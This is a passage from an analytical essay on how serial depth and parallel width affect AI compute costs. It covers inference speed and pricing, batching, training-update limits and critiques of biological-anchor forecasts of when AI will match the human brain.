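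The width appears useful because choosing a sensible next step draws on much stored knowledge, as it did when Kasparov judged a chess position. Designers have reduced the width without reducing the stored knowledge. Qwen3-235B, one of the models that Sharma and Chopra tested, uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. This cuts the arithmetic per token about tenfold, but the machine still has to hold all the parameters in memory.

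The strongest systems perform many operations in parallel within each step and run many steps in sequence, and some also make several attempts in parallel. In *HeavySkill* (2026), a model makes several attempts in parallel and then reasons through them in sequence. This did better than majority voting, and it often recovered the right answer when fewer than half of the attempts had found it. An account of intelligence must include both parallel and serial computation to explain why each step needs billions of operations and why thousands of tokens of reasoning help so much.

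For the cost argument, the important question is whether a longer chain can replace a wide step. It can up to a point, since a small model with extra computation can match a much larger one on problems that it already solves some of the time, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, note from earlier work. Their own tests used five cheap models and priced every call. On 60 mathematics problems, the results for the best of these models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and for the more expensive Claude Opus 5.5 were:

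| Model and method | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, one answer | 46 | $0.051 |
| Flash, two answers, first kept if they differ | 47 | $0.098 |
| Flash, one answer, criticised and revised | 48 | $0.096 |
| Flash, three answers, then a choice | 52 | $0.176 |
| Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | $0.103 |

A single answer in these tests could already run to 131,072 tokens, so the table shows the effect of adding computation to a model that could already reason at length. Revising an answer cost nearly the same as sampling twice, and the two methods' scores differed by one problem. Neither method matched Opus, which solved more problems than Flash with three answers and cost less. On programming, Flash solved 99 tasks with a single answer per task, compared with 93 for Opus, at less than half the cost. The method of choosing between answers mattered more on programming than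 the number of answers. Choosing the stored program that passed the most public examples gave 453 correct submissions out of 500 across the five models, while letting the model judge the same programs gave 376.

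## What serial speed costs when models are run and trained

A language model writes its chain of thought one token at a time, so the cost argument also depends on how fast machines can produce tokens in sequence and how much more it costs to produce them faster.

### The claim of 10,000-fold speed

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a machine could think as well as a person and 10,000 times faster. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second. If the work of one neural spike takes a thousand switches in a row, the machine does the work of a million successive spikes each second. An unusually fast neuron fires only a hundred times a second, so the machine is 10,000 times faster.

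The inputs are rough. A 3 GHz chip would raise the ratio to 30,000, and the peak of 453 spikes a second that Carlsmith cites would lower it to about 2,200. The thousand switches are probably generous, though. On the book's website, *How smart could a superintelligence get?* explains that this figure counts only switches that must happen in sequence, not the total number of transistors working in parallel. A simple model neuron with a thousand inputs can multiply them all by their connection strengths at once, then add the results in pairs in ten rounds. At four clock cycles per operation, that takes 44 cycles. Real neurons are more complicated, and according to the same page, nobody agrees on how many transistors it takes to simulate whether one fires. But extra transistors lengthen the calculation only if they have to switch in sequence.

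The claim is therefore about the latency of one unit with as much hardware as it needs. It leaves out the time signals take to travel between units and the price of the hardware.

Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI had objected to comparisons of this kind in a January 2024 forum post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A GPU's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but the chip finishes nothing useful in that time. On Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, reading from the nearest cache takes about 30 cycles, and reading from the next takes 200 to 350. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. A typical language model has around 100 layers, each with at least two such multiplications in sequence. That comes to 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds (28 million clock cycles)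 per token, so the model can write 50 tokens a second.

Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and that throughput was the better comparison. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same as an H100. A large model at the time needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token, so that much computation could have produced 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second.

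The figure of 50 tokens a second assumes that the chip is used efficiently. If the multiplications are so small that they leave most of the A100's capacity unused, the same 200 steps take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second. Erdil had found roughly the speed at which generation starts to get expensive, which is well below the maximum possible speed.

### Speeds in 2026

Standard speeds have hardly changed since then. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 68.2 tokens a second in February 2026, according to Edwards's *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (2026). But companies now also sell much faster service. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model. OpenAI said this was up to 14 times the standard speed, which would make the standard speed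 about 54 tokens a second.

| Model and service | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 68 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast mode | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | about 170 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 |
| gpt-oss-120B on Cerebras chips | about 3,000 |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a median for live traffic from Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*. The last two models are smaller than the others. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model* (2025) reported the speed of gpt-oss-120B, which uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token.

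In the discussion under the post, Erdil compared these speeds with that of a quick typist, who writes about one word a second. Counting 50 tokens as about 20 words, Ultrafast writes 300 times as fast as a person. The ratio is larger for sequential steps. If GPT-5.6 Sol has about 100 layers, it goes through 75,000 layer steps a second in Ultrafast mode, which is 750 times the brain's rate of about 100 neural steps a second. Both ratios are well below 10,000, and neither measures the speed of thinking, because a model may need thousands of tokens for something that a person sees at a glance, or the reverse.

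### How much faster machines could go

Specialised hardware could run models at closer to the clock rate. An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil with a design that has a separate multiplier for every connection in the network, as a brain has a separate synapse. Each layer would take about ten clock cycles, and the machine would run about a million times as fast as a brain. A model with 175 billion parameters would need as many multipliers as 310,000 H100s contain.

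Erdil answered that a chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers, enough for a brain-sized network, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes 1/300,000 of a second to cross a kilometre, so a single clock for the whole chip could run at no more than about 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer instead proposed thousands of separate chips joined by optical links, with data passing through them in stages. This would keep the clocks fast, but a single chain of thought occupies only one layer at a time, so in a network of 100 layers, 99 per cent of the multipliers would be idle. The engineer agreed that slower systems that share their hardware among many jobs produce much more economic value from the same silicon and power.

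Power density suggests a similar limit. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If the layer that produces this heat is a millimetre thick, that is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, about 65,000 times as much as a brain. If both used the same energy per operation, the chip could do 65,000 times as much work in the same volume and use all of it to run faster. An H100 uses about 30 times as much power as a brain for a similar number of operations, which reduces the advantage to about 2,000 times. Memory and cooling, which take up most of a real machine, would reduce it further.

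A ratio of thousands is therefore a plausible limit for specialised machines, but a poor predictor of the ratio anyone will pay for.

### Why faster tokens cost more

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) analyses the consequences, and its simplest case is a model that fits on one chip. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 16 gigabytes, and an H100 can read 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading them all once takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.016 milliseconds, so if the chip serves a single user, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

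The chip can use the same reading to produce tokens for other users. The requests it handles in one pass are called a *batch*. Up to a batch of about 300, the arithmetic takes no longer than the reading, so every user still gets 206 tokens a second. At $2 an hour for the chip, the cost falls from $2.70 per million tokens with one user to about one cent with 300. Larger batches slow every user down without reducing the cost per token any further.

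Real savings are smaller. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6.

Batching lowers the cost of serial work. Although a single chain of thought can't be split among 300 chips, one chip can advance 300 chains at once because they don't depend on each other. A long chain is cheap if it runs alongside many others and the result can wait, but running it alone can cost hundreds of times as much per token.

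A user who wants Llama 3 8B to write faster than 206 tokens a second needs more chips. If two chips hold half of the parameters each, they read them in half the time. But each chip then has only part of every result, so the chips have to exchange partial sums, about four times in each layer. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, an exchange among *N* chips takes 2(√*N* − 1) microseconds. For the larger Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and takes up 140 gigabytes, this gives:

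| H100s | Reading (milliseconds) | Exchanges (milliseconds) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |

Adding chips beyond 26 makes the model slower. Erdil notes that without these delays, a provider could in principle quadruple the speed every time it doubled the cost per token.

In this version, even the top speed costs only about three times the minimum per token. On real networks, limited bandwidth makes the top speed much more expensive. All the users in a batch share one reading of the parameters, but each user's partial sums have to travel separately. Fast systems therefore use smaller batches, so fewer users share each reading.

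Erdil's full model includes this effect, along with fixed delays of several microseconds for starting each exchange and each multiplication. In one economical arrangement, eight H100s serve Llama 3.1 405B to 58 users at once, at 61 tokens a second each and $1.31 per million tokens. The highest possible speed is 122 tokens a second, on 48 H100s. Serving only one user on all 48 would cost about $220 per million tokens, nearly 170 times as much for twice the speed. Sharing them among a few users would cut the cost considerably and reduce the speed only slightly.

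Adding layers to a model slows it down more than widening the layers does. In Erdil's approximation, the shortest time per token grows in proportion to the number of layers, but only as the two-thirds power of their width. For models of the usual shape, each token therefore takes about ten times as long when the model has a hundred times as many parameters. Google's PaLM models fit this well. The best times for the models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token.

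Each new token also becomes more expensive as a chain grows, because the model has to reread the numbers it stored for every earlier token. Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 kilobytes per token, so after 100,000 tokens the chip reads 36 gigabytes to write one more. Batching doesn't help, because each user has a separate set of stored numbers. Erdil calculates that this reading alone costs about $6 per million tokens. DeepSeek-V3, which stores the numbers in compressed form, needs only a sixth as much.

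### Guessing ahead

*Speculative decoding* shortens the wait for each token. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with a token of its own, and the small model continues from there. The rule for accepting guesses gives any text exactly the same probability as if the large model had written it alone.

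With five guesses at a time and an 80 per cent chance of accepting each, the large model advances by an average of 3.4 tokens per pass. Erdil estimates that this makes Llama 3 70B about 66 per cent faster at the same cost per token and doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B.

Like branch prediction in a processor core, the method does some work that is thrown away in order to finish sooner. It also shows that generating text is less serial than it looks, because although each token depends on all the earlier ones, a much smaller model can often predict it, and the larger model can check several predictions in parallel.

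### Chips built for low latency

Groq's chips store a model's parameters next to the arithmetic units and read up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times as much as an H100. But each chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so Llama 3 70B would need about 300 of them, even at one byte per parameter. Faster memory also does not reduce communication delays between chips, and according to Erdil, Groq was only two to three times as fast in 2024 as the fastest provider on Nvidia hardware.

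Cerebras avoids many of those delays by making a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer. The third version of the chip has 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer and reads it at 21 petabytes a second, more than 6,000 times the H100's rate. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* describes Codex-Spark as the first GPT model to run on hardware other than Nvidia's. It adds that OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras reportedly covers up to 750 megawatts of computing power.

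The Ultrafast version of GPT-5.6 Sol also runs on these wafers. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports that it runs at 11 times the speed of Claude Fable 5 and five times that of Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode. Each token still takes 1.3 milliseconds, or more than a million cycles of a 1 GHz clock.

Ordinary GPUs have become faster at this too. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, reports that GPT-6 Astra runs at up to eight times its standard speed on Blackwell chips. If that standard speed is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's, this is up to about 400 tokens a second, eight times the limit Erdil calculated for efficient use of an A100.

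In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern expects much larger speedups. A program that takes a Cerebras system 1.5 seconds to write might take 10 milliseconds if engineers combined every available trick. They could build a model's parameters permanently into a chip's circuits, give the model a larger vocabulary so it needs fewer tokens, and merge several layers into one wide layer. The last two save time by removing sequential steps, and the result would be a smaller, shallower model. Nobody has combined all of these, so the 10-millisecond estimate is a guess.

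### What companies charge for speed

On 7 February 2026, Anthropic launched a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast as normal. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that it cost six times the standard price. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, noted that an introductory discount halved this until 16 February. For later models, the price of fast mode has been only twice the standard price:

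| Model | Standard price per million output tokens | Fast price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $25 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $25 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $100 |

The prices for Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which again gives a speed of up to 2.5 times the standard. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports roughly the same speed for Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* sets fast mode at twice the usual rates and batch processing at a 50 per cent discount, so the model costs four times as much in fast mode as in batch. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* gives a speed of up to 2.5 times the standard for GPT-5.6 Sol and guarantees large customers more than 80 tokens a second. The August announcement of Ultrafast gave no price.

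The premium charged for fast mode doesn't necessarily show what the extra speed costs the provider. It fell from six times the standard price to twice within months, while the advertised gain in speed stayed the same. Cheaper methods could explain the drop, but so could competition or a decision to sell more of the service. Fast mode also doubles the price of input tokens, which the model already reads in parallel, so the premium looks more like a flat surcharge than a measure of expense. Customers may be willing to pay much more. Erdil found that the speeds providers offered in 2024 made sense if the value customers placed on a token rose with roughly the cube of its speed. A 2.5-fold gain would then be worth nearly 16 times the price.

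Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and other interactive work, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. Those tasks contain the longest chains of serial steps, but users usually aren't waiting for the output as it is generated.

The gap between input and output prices is more informative. Both companies charge five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, although a model does about the same arithmetic for each. Erdil independently estimates that writing an answer uses the hardware three to five times less efficiently than reading a prompt, which is consistent with the price gap. On current hardware, then, producing tokens in order makes each one about three to five times as expensive.

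### Training as a chain of updates

Training also has a serial chain. In each update, the machine processes a batch of text, calculates how to change the parameters so that the model would predict the text better, and changes them. The next update can't begin until then, because it starts from the changed parameters. The examples within a batch don't depend on each other, so many chips can process them in parallel. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in about 1.2 million updates, each using up to 16 million tokens.

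Larger batches mean fewer updates, but only up to a point. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction to change the parameters, and averaging over more examples reduces the noise. Once the noise is small, further examples add little. In 2018 Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a simple rule describes this well. If *B* is the batch size and *B*꜀ is a constant called the *critical batch size*, training to a given level of skill takes

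- *S*(1 + *B*꜀/*B*) updates, where *S* is the smallest number that would be enough with huge batches, and
- *E*(1 + *B*/*B*꜀) examples, where *E* is the smallest number that would be enough with tiny ones.

| Batch size | Updates, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One-hundredth of critical | 101 | 1.01 |
| One-tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
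| Ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |

The number of updates measures depth and the number of examples measures work, so this is the trade that the cost argument's second premise describes, and here researchers can measure it. Switching a run from the critical batch size to tiny batches would save at most half the examples, and getting nearly all of that modest saving would take about fifty times as many updates. Tiny batches also leave the arithmetic units idle while parameters load, as happens when a model serves a single user, so the run could easily cost more than before.

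The critical batch size changes during training. In 2025 William Merrill and colleagues measured it directly in language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and found that it started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. They then retrained the smaller model, starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size grew, and reached a slightly better result with 43 per cent fewer updates. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that the critical size depends mainly on the amount of training data and hardly at all on the model's size. Longer training runs can therefore use larger batches, so the number of updates doesn't have to grow as fast as the data.

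Each update also has a minimum duration, because signals must pass forward through every layer and back again. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, with four exchanges per layer in each direction, so an update requires about a thousand exchanges. At 30 microseconds per exchange, an update takes at least 0.03 seconds, and 1.2 million updates take at least ten hours. The actual run took about 78 days, nearly 200 times as long, so its length depended on throughput, not latency.

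Much larger runs would eventually reach this limit. If each update takes at least a tenth of a second, a three-month run can make at most 78 million updates. At 60 million tokens per update, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, the run can cover 4.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. That is enough to train a model with about 230 trillion parameters at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, using roughly 7 × 10³⁰ operations. A bigger run would have to last longer or use larger batches, however many chips it had.

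Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph reached a similar figure in 2024 with a much more careful estimate. They calculated that three-month training runs would begin to waste a significant share of the hardware on moving data above about 10²⁸ operations, roughly a hundred times the largest run at the time, and would be infeasible above about 10³¹. Both limits rise if batches can grow faster than they assumed, or if developers build models with fewer, wider layers.

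Reinforcement learning, which companies use to train models to reason, puts a longer chain of serial steps inside each update, because the model has to finish writing its answers before a program can score them. At 50 tokens a second, an answer of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes, and 3,000 updates in a row would take 69 days, even with unlimited chips. At 750 tokens a second, the same updates would take less than five days. Developers can also shorten the wait by letting the model start new answers before the latest update is ready, although it then learns partly from answers that an older version of itself wrote.

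## How far the asymmetry could lower estimates of the compute needed

Forecasters have often estimated when AI will match people by asking when computers will match the brain's computing power. If a machine with fast serial steps can do the brain's work in fewer operations, these forecasts overestimate the computation needed. The size of the overestimate depends on how much of the brain's work is deep, how many operations a serial method saves on that work, and what each serial operation costs.

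### The brain as a yardstick

Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing speed on the retina, the part of the brain whose computations neuroscientists understand best. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, a million cells each detect edges or motion ten times a second, and each detection takes about 100 calculations, for a total of a billion calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. Scaling up gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Moravec settled on 10¹³, according to Yudkowsky, or 10¹⁴, according to Carlsmith. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he predicted human-level AI by about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be fast enough. Supercomputers had reached that speed by then, but no one had built human-level AI.

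J. Storrs Hall, who wrote about nanotechnology and AI, is one of the few people who asked whether human-equivalent processing power (HEPP) has to be serial or parallel. In *HEPP*, a post for the Foresight Institute, he used Amdahl's law to argue that chips with many processors won't help much if intelligence is strongly serial, but that the hardware for AI already existed if intelligence divides well into parallel tasks. Hall expected it to divide well, because the brain is enormously parallel, much of its work is visual, and standard AI techniques such as search also split up easily. He did not ask whether a fast serial chip could manage with fewer operations.

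His example of search shows why that matters. Suppose a chess program looks six moves ahead, three for each side, with 35 choices at every move. There are 1.8 billion final positions, and enough processors could examine them all at once. A program that works through them in order can use alpha-beta pruning to skip lines that earlier results have ruled out. With the best possible ordering, it examines only about 86,000 positions. A partly parallel program can keep nearly all of this saving if it finishes with the first move and then examines the other 34 at the same time.

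Carlsmith's estimate is much more thorough than Moravec's. Its main method assigns 1 to 100 FLOP to each of the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes that reach synapses every second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹ below 10 per cent. Carlsmith does not estimate the minimum needed, and compares the exercise to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

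Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used Carlsmith's work to forecast when developers could afford to train AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She assumed that such a model would need about ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. Her formula for training is

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α.

Here *F* is the computation per second of the model's experience, *H* is the number of seconds before the model can learn whether something worked, and *KP*^α is the number of trials a model with *P* parameters needs. The median ranges from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on whether *H* is seconds or years.

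She combined this with other "anchors", including the computation in a human childhood (about 10²⁴ FLOP) and in the whole evolution of animals with neurons (about 10⁴¹). *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 explainer by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the resulting forecast as a 10 per cent chance by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052.

All these estimates count operations and ignore depth. In Cotra's formula, *F* is 10¹⁶ both for a model that makes one pass a second with 10¹⁶ operations and for one that makes ten passes a second with 10¹⁵ operations each. If both have the same number of layers, the second model performs ten times as many sequential steps per second. Cotra mentions serial time in a footnote, but only as a limit on the length of training. With a very long *H*, training would take too long unless the model made thousands of passes a second.

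Carlsmith's sample tasks have deadlines, such as six hours for a mathematics competition, and the report excludes giant lookup tables, the extreme way to avoid depth. But its answer is still a number of operations per second. Later work also counts operations. Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's framework treats compute, measured in FLOP, as a key bottleneck. In a 2023 extension of that framework for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asks how much compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020.

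### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky (2021) attacked this way of forecasting in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a fictional dialogue in which a character called Eliezer speaks for him. He invented the lines for Moravec and Open Philanthropy.

Yudkowsky's main objection, which is unrelated to serial speed, is that brains and AIs will use computation in completely different ways. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that the brain's operation count is as poor a guide to AI as its power consumption. In his view, the operation count seems more relevant only because people know so little about how brains and future AIs use computation.

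But elsewhere in the dialogue he relies directly on serial speed. He asks the reader to imagine running a spreadsheet on a computer with a clock rate of 100 cycles a second. The computer might need a billion processor cores to look up stored results in time, but this would not show that spreadsheets require that much computation. He concludes that a skilled enough builder could make general intelligence with fewer total operations on a machine that can do a billion sequential operations a second than on one that can do a hundred. He calls this "the sort of proposition that a clear thinker should simply accept as obvious".

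Yudkowsky concludes that a machine could match the brain with less computation, but he doesn't say how much less. The conclusion is probably true, because it would hold even if serial methods needed less computation for only 1 per cent of the brain's work. A forecaster needs to know whether the saving is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, and Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how much of the brain's work could be done this way. He also has other reasons to expect a more efficient machine. Exact hardware can imitate noisy hardware more easily than the reverse, and evolution has had little time to refine general intelligence. Either could reduce the compute needed by more than serial depth does.

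Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended the anchors in a reply that Alexander quotes in *Biological Anchors*. Karnofsky said he would take power use seriously as a yardstick if AI had systematically improved as it used more power, and had shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses. He thought AI's progress had roughly followed this pattern with computation. He also said he wouldn't bet on human-level AI, at least if it came in the next few decades, using software "well over 100x as efficient as the human brain", whatever might be possible in principle.

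Much of this disagreement is about which machine's compute to estimate. Yudkowsky's claim about serial speed is about what a skilled enough builder could do. Cotra and Karnofsky had in mind the first such machine that real researchers will build, and Cotra's tenfold allowance over the brain partly reflects comparisons in which evolved systems usually beat designed ones. A serial shortcut reduces the compute needed for that first machine only if somebody has found it by then.

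### What the anchors got right and wrong

By 2026, a date in the 2050s no longer looked plausible. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He found that much of Cotra's model had held up. AI had improved mainly through more computation, as she expected, and her forecasts of how fast spending would grow and prices would fall were close. The new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared.

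The big error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of skill had halved every 16 months. She assumed that it would halve more slowly for human-level AI, every two to three years. Alexander cites a 2025 review by John Crox, which used Epoch AI's data and found that algorithms had become three times as efficient each year, rather than 1.3 times. Effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms, had grown 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

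None of these figures measures depth separately, so they don't show whether serial methods contributed to the faster progress. But Alexander sees only two breaks in AI trends so far, and one came in 2024, when long chains of thought arrived and models began to use much more computation while answering. Cotra's model had no measure of this extra computation, though Alexander thinks its effect was too small to explain much of her error.

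Mixture-of-experts, a design that adds no depth, cuts Qwen3-235B's arithmetic about tenfold. In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky named it as a technique that might make AI cheaper, though he doubted it would succeed. To save as much by adding depth, a machine would have to move at least nine-tenths of its work to serial methods.

### A simple cost model

That last figure assumes that the serial operations themselves cost almost nothing. A formula that none of these writers gives, but that is easy to write down, includes their price. Suppose a share *s* of the brain's work serves deep tasks. A serial method cuts the number of operations on those tasks by a factor *k*, and each serial operation costs *r* times as much as a parallel one. The cost of the mixed machine, relative to one that does everything in parallel, is

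(1 − *s*) + *s* · *r*/*k*.

The saving depends heavily on how common the deep tasks are. If *k* = 1,000,000 and *r* = 100, the deep tasks cost a ten-thousandth of what they did before. When *s* is 0.1, the total is 0.9 + 0.00001, a saving of about 10 per cent. When *s* is 0.9, the total is 0.1 + 0.00009, a saving of about 90 per cent.

The other two quantities matter only through their ratio:

| Share of deep work (*s*) | *k* is 10,000 times *r* | *k* is 10 times *r* | *k* is twice *r* | *k* equals *r* |
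|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 1 |

When *r* equals *k*, the serial method saves nothing, and when *r* is larger than *k*, it needs more compute than the parallel method. Once *k* is ten times *r*, the serial method already achieves most of the possible saving, so a better serial algorithm adds little.

*k* differs from task to task, and a sensible designer would use the serial method only where it is cheaper. Suppose 10 per cent of the work has a *k* of a million and another 20 per cent has a *k* of 50. If *r* is 100, only the first group is worth moving, and the total cost falls to 0.90 of the original. A specialised chip that brought *r* down to 5 would make both groups worth moving, and the total would fall to 0.72. Cheaper serial hardware therefore helps mainly by making it worthwhile to move tasks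 with a modest *k*.

If serial methods could replace half of the brain's work, which is the top of the earlier guess, Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would fall to 5 × 10¹⁴ at best. This reduction, at most twofold, is small compared with the estimate's range, which spans a factor of 10,000, and is less than the tenfold allowance Cotra made in the other direction. A hundredfold saving, which Karnofsky doubted, would require at least 99 per cent of the work to be deep.

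The asymmetry may not lower Carlsmith's estimate even by half, because the estimate is meant to be high enough for any task the brain can do. Carlsmith reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expected the brain to do at least some tasks nearly optimally, using most of its resources. If vision is such a task, a machine needs to compute at nearly the brain's full rate whenever it looks at something, even if it needs far less computation for arithmetic at other times. Serial shortcuts would then reduce the machine's average computation but not how much hardware it needs.

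The effect on dates is smaller still, because effective compute grows so fast. If serial methods cut the computation for training by the factor in the first column, the required amount becomes available this much sooner:

| Saving in compute | Smallest share of deep work that allows it | Growth of 10.7-fold a year | Growth of 3.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 3.5 months | 6.5 months |
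| 10 times | 90% | 12 months | 22 months |
| 100 times | 99% | 23 months | 43 months |

These figures assume that training compute falls in proportion to *F*. In Cotra's formula it could fall faster, since a model that calculates answers may need fewer parameters than one that stores them. If *P* fell in proportion to *F* and α were 1, halving *F* would cut training compute to a quarter. But the table may count some reductions twice, because the 10.7-fold growth already includes serial methods that researchers have found.

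### Ordinary programs as a serial coprocessor

Many language models can already use some of these serial methods by writing a program, running it on an ordinary processor and reading the output. This version of Byrnes's mixed machine did not require a new chip design.

For the circuit of a million gates, a model with 100 billion parameters does 2 × 10¹⁷ operations if it writes one token per gate. If it instead needs 200 tokens to write a program and read the result, it does 4 × 10¹³ operations, or 5,000 times fewer. The processor that runs the program uses very little energy by comparison. A million instructions at a nanojoule each use a millijoule, while the 200 tokens use about 84 joules on an H100 at a third of its peak rate.

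The high price of a serial operation therefore barely matters here. The cost of having the model hand over the task limits the savings, so the formula needs another term. If *h* is that cost as a fraction of the cost of the parallel method, the total becomes (1 − *s*) + *s*(*r*/*k* + *h*). In this example *h* is 1/5,000. The model can add 17 and 25 in a single token, so for that task *h* is about 200 and calling a program is wasteful.

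A model that can run code can do exact arithmetic, long simulations and exhaustive searches, and can test its own answers. This makes it more capable, but much of this is work that brains could never do in a reasonable time, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed to match what brains already do. The network still has to interpret vague requests, choose what to compute, recall relevant facts and detect results that make no sense.

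Cotra's examples of jobs that AI might automate include customer service calls and factory work. In a call, a conventional program can look up an account or find a free appointment with very little compute. Coping with accents, background noise and the many ways that people describe the same problem takes far more. Factory tasks such as tying knots or folding cloth also depend mostly on seeing and moving. Cotra counts FLOP partly because the unit applies to conventional programs as well as neural networks, so her framework can include a machine that combines the two. But the program would add almost nothing to *F*, and the brain's operation count doesn't show how much smaller the network could be.

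The people who do these jobs also use computers. Spreadsheets, for example, replaced clerks adding columns of figures by hand decades ago. Employers now pay people mostly for tasks that ordinary programs could not take over cheaply, so the share of deep work with a known serial shortcut is probably lower in today's jobs than in human thinking as a whole.
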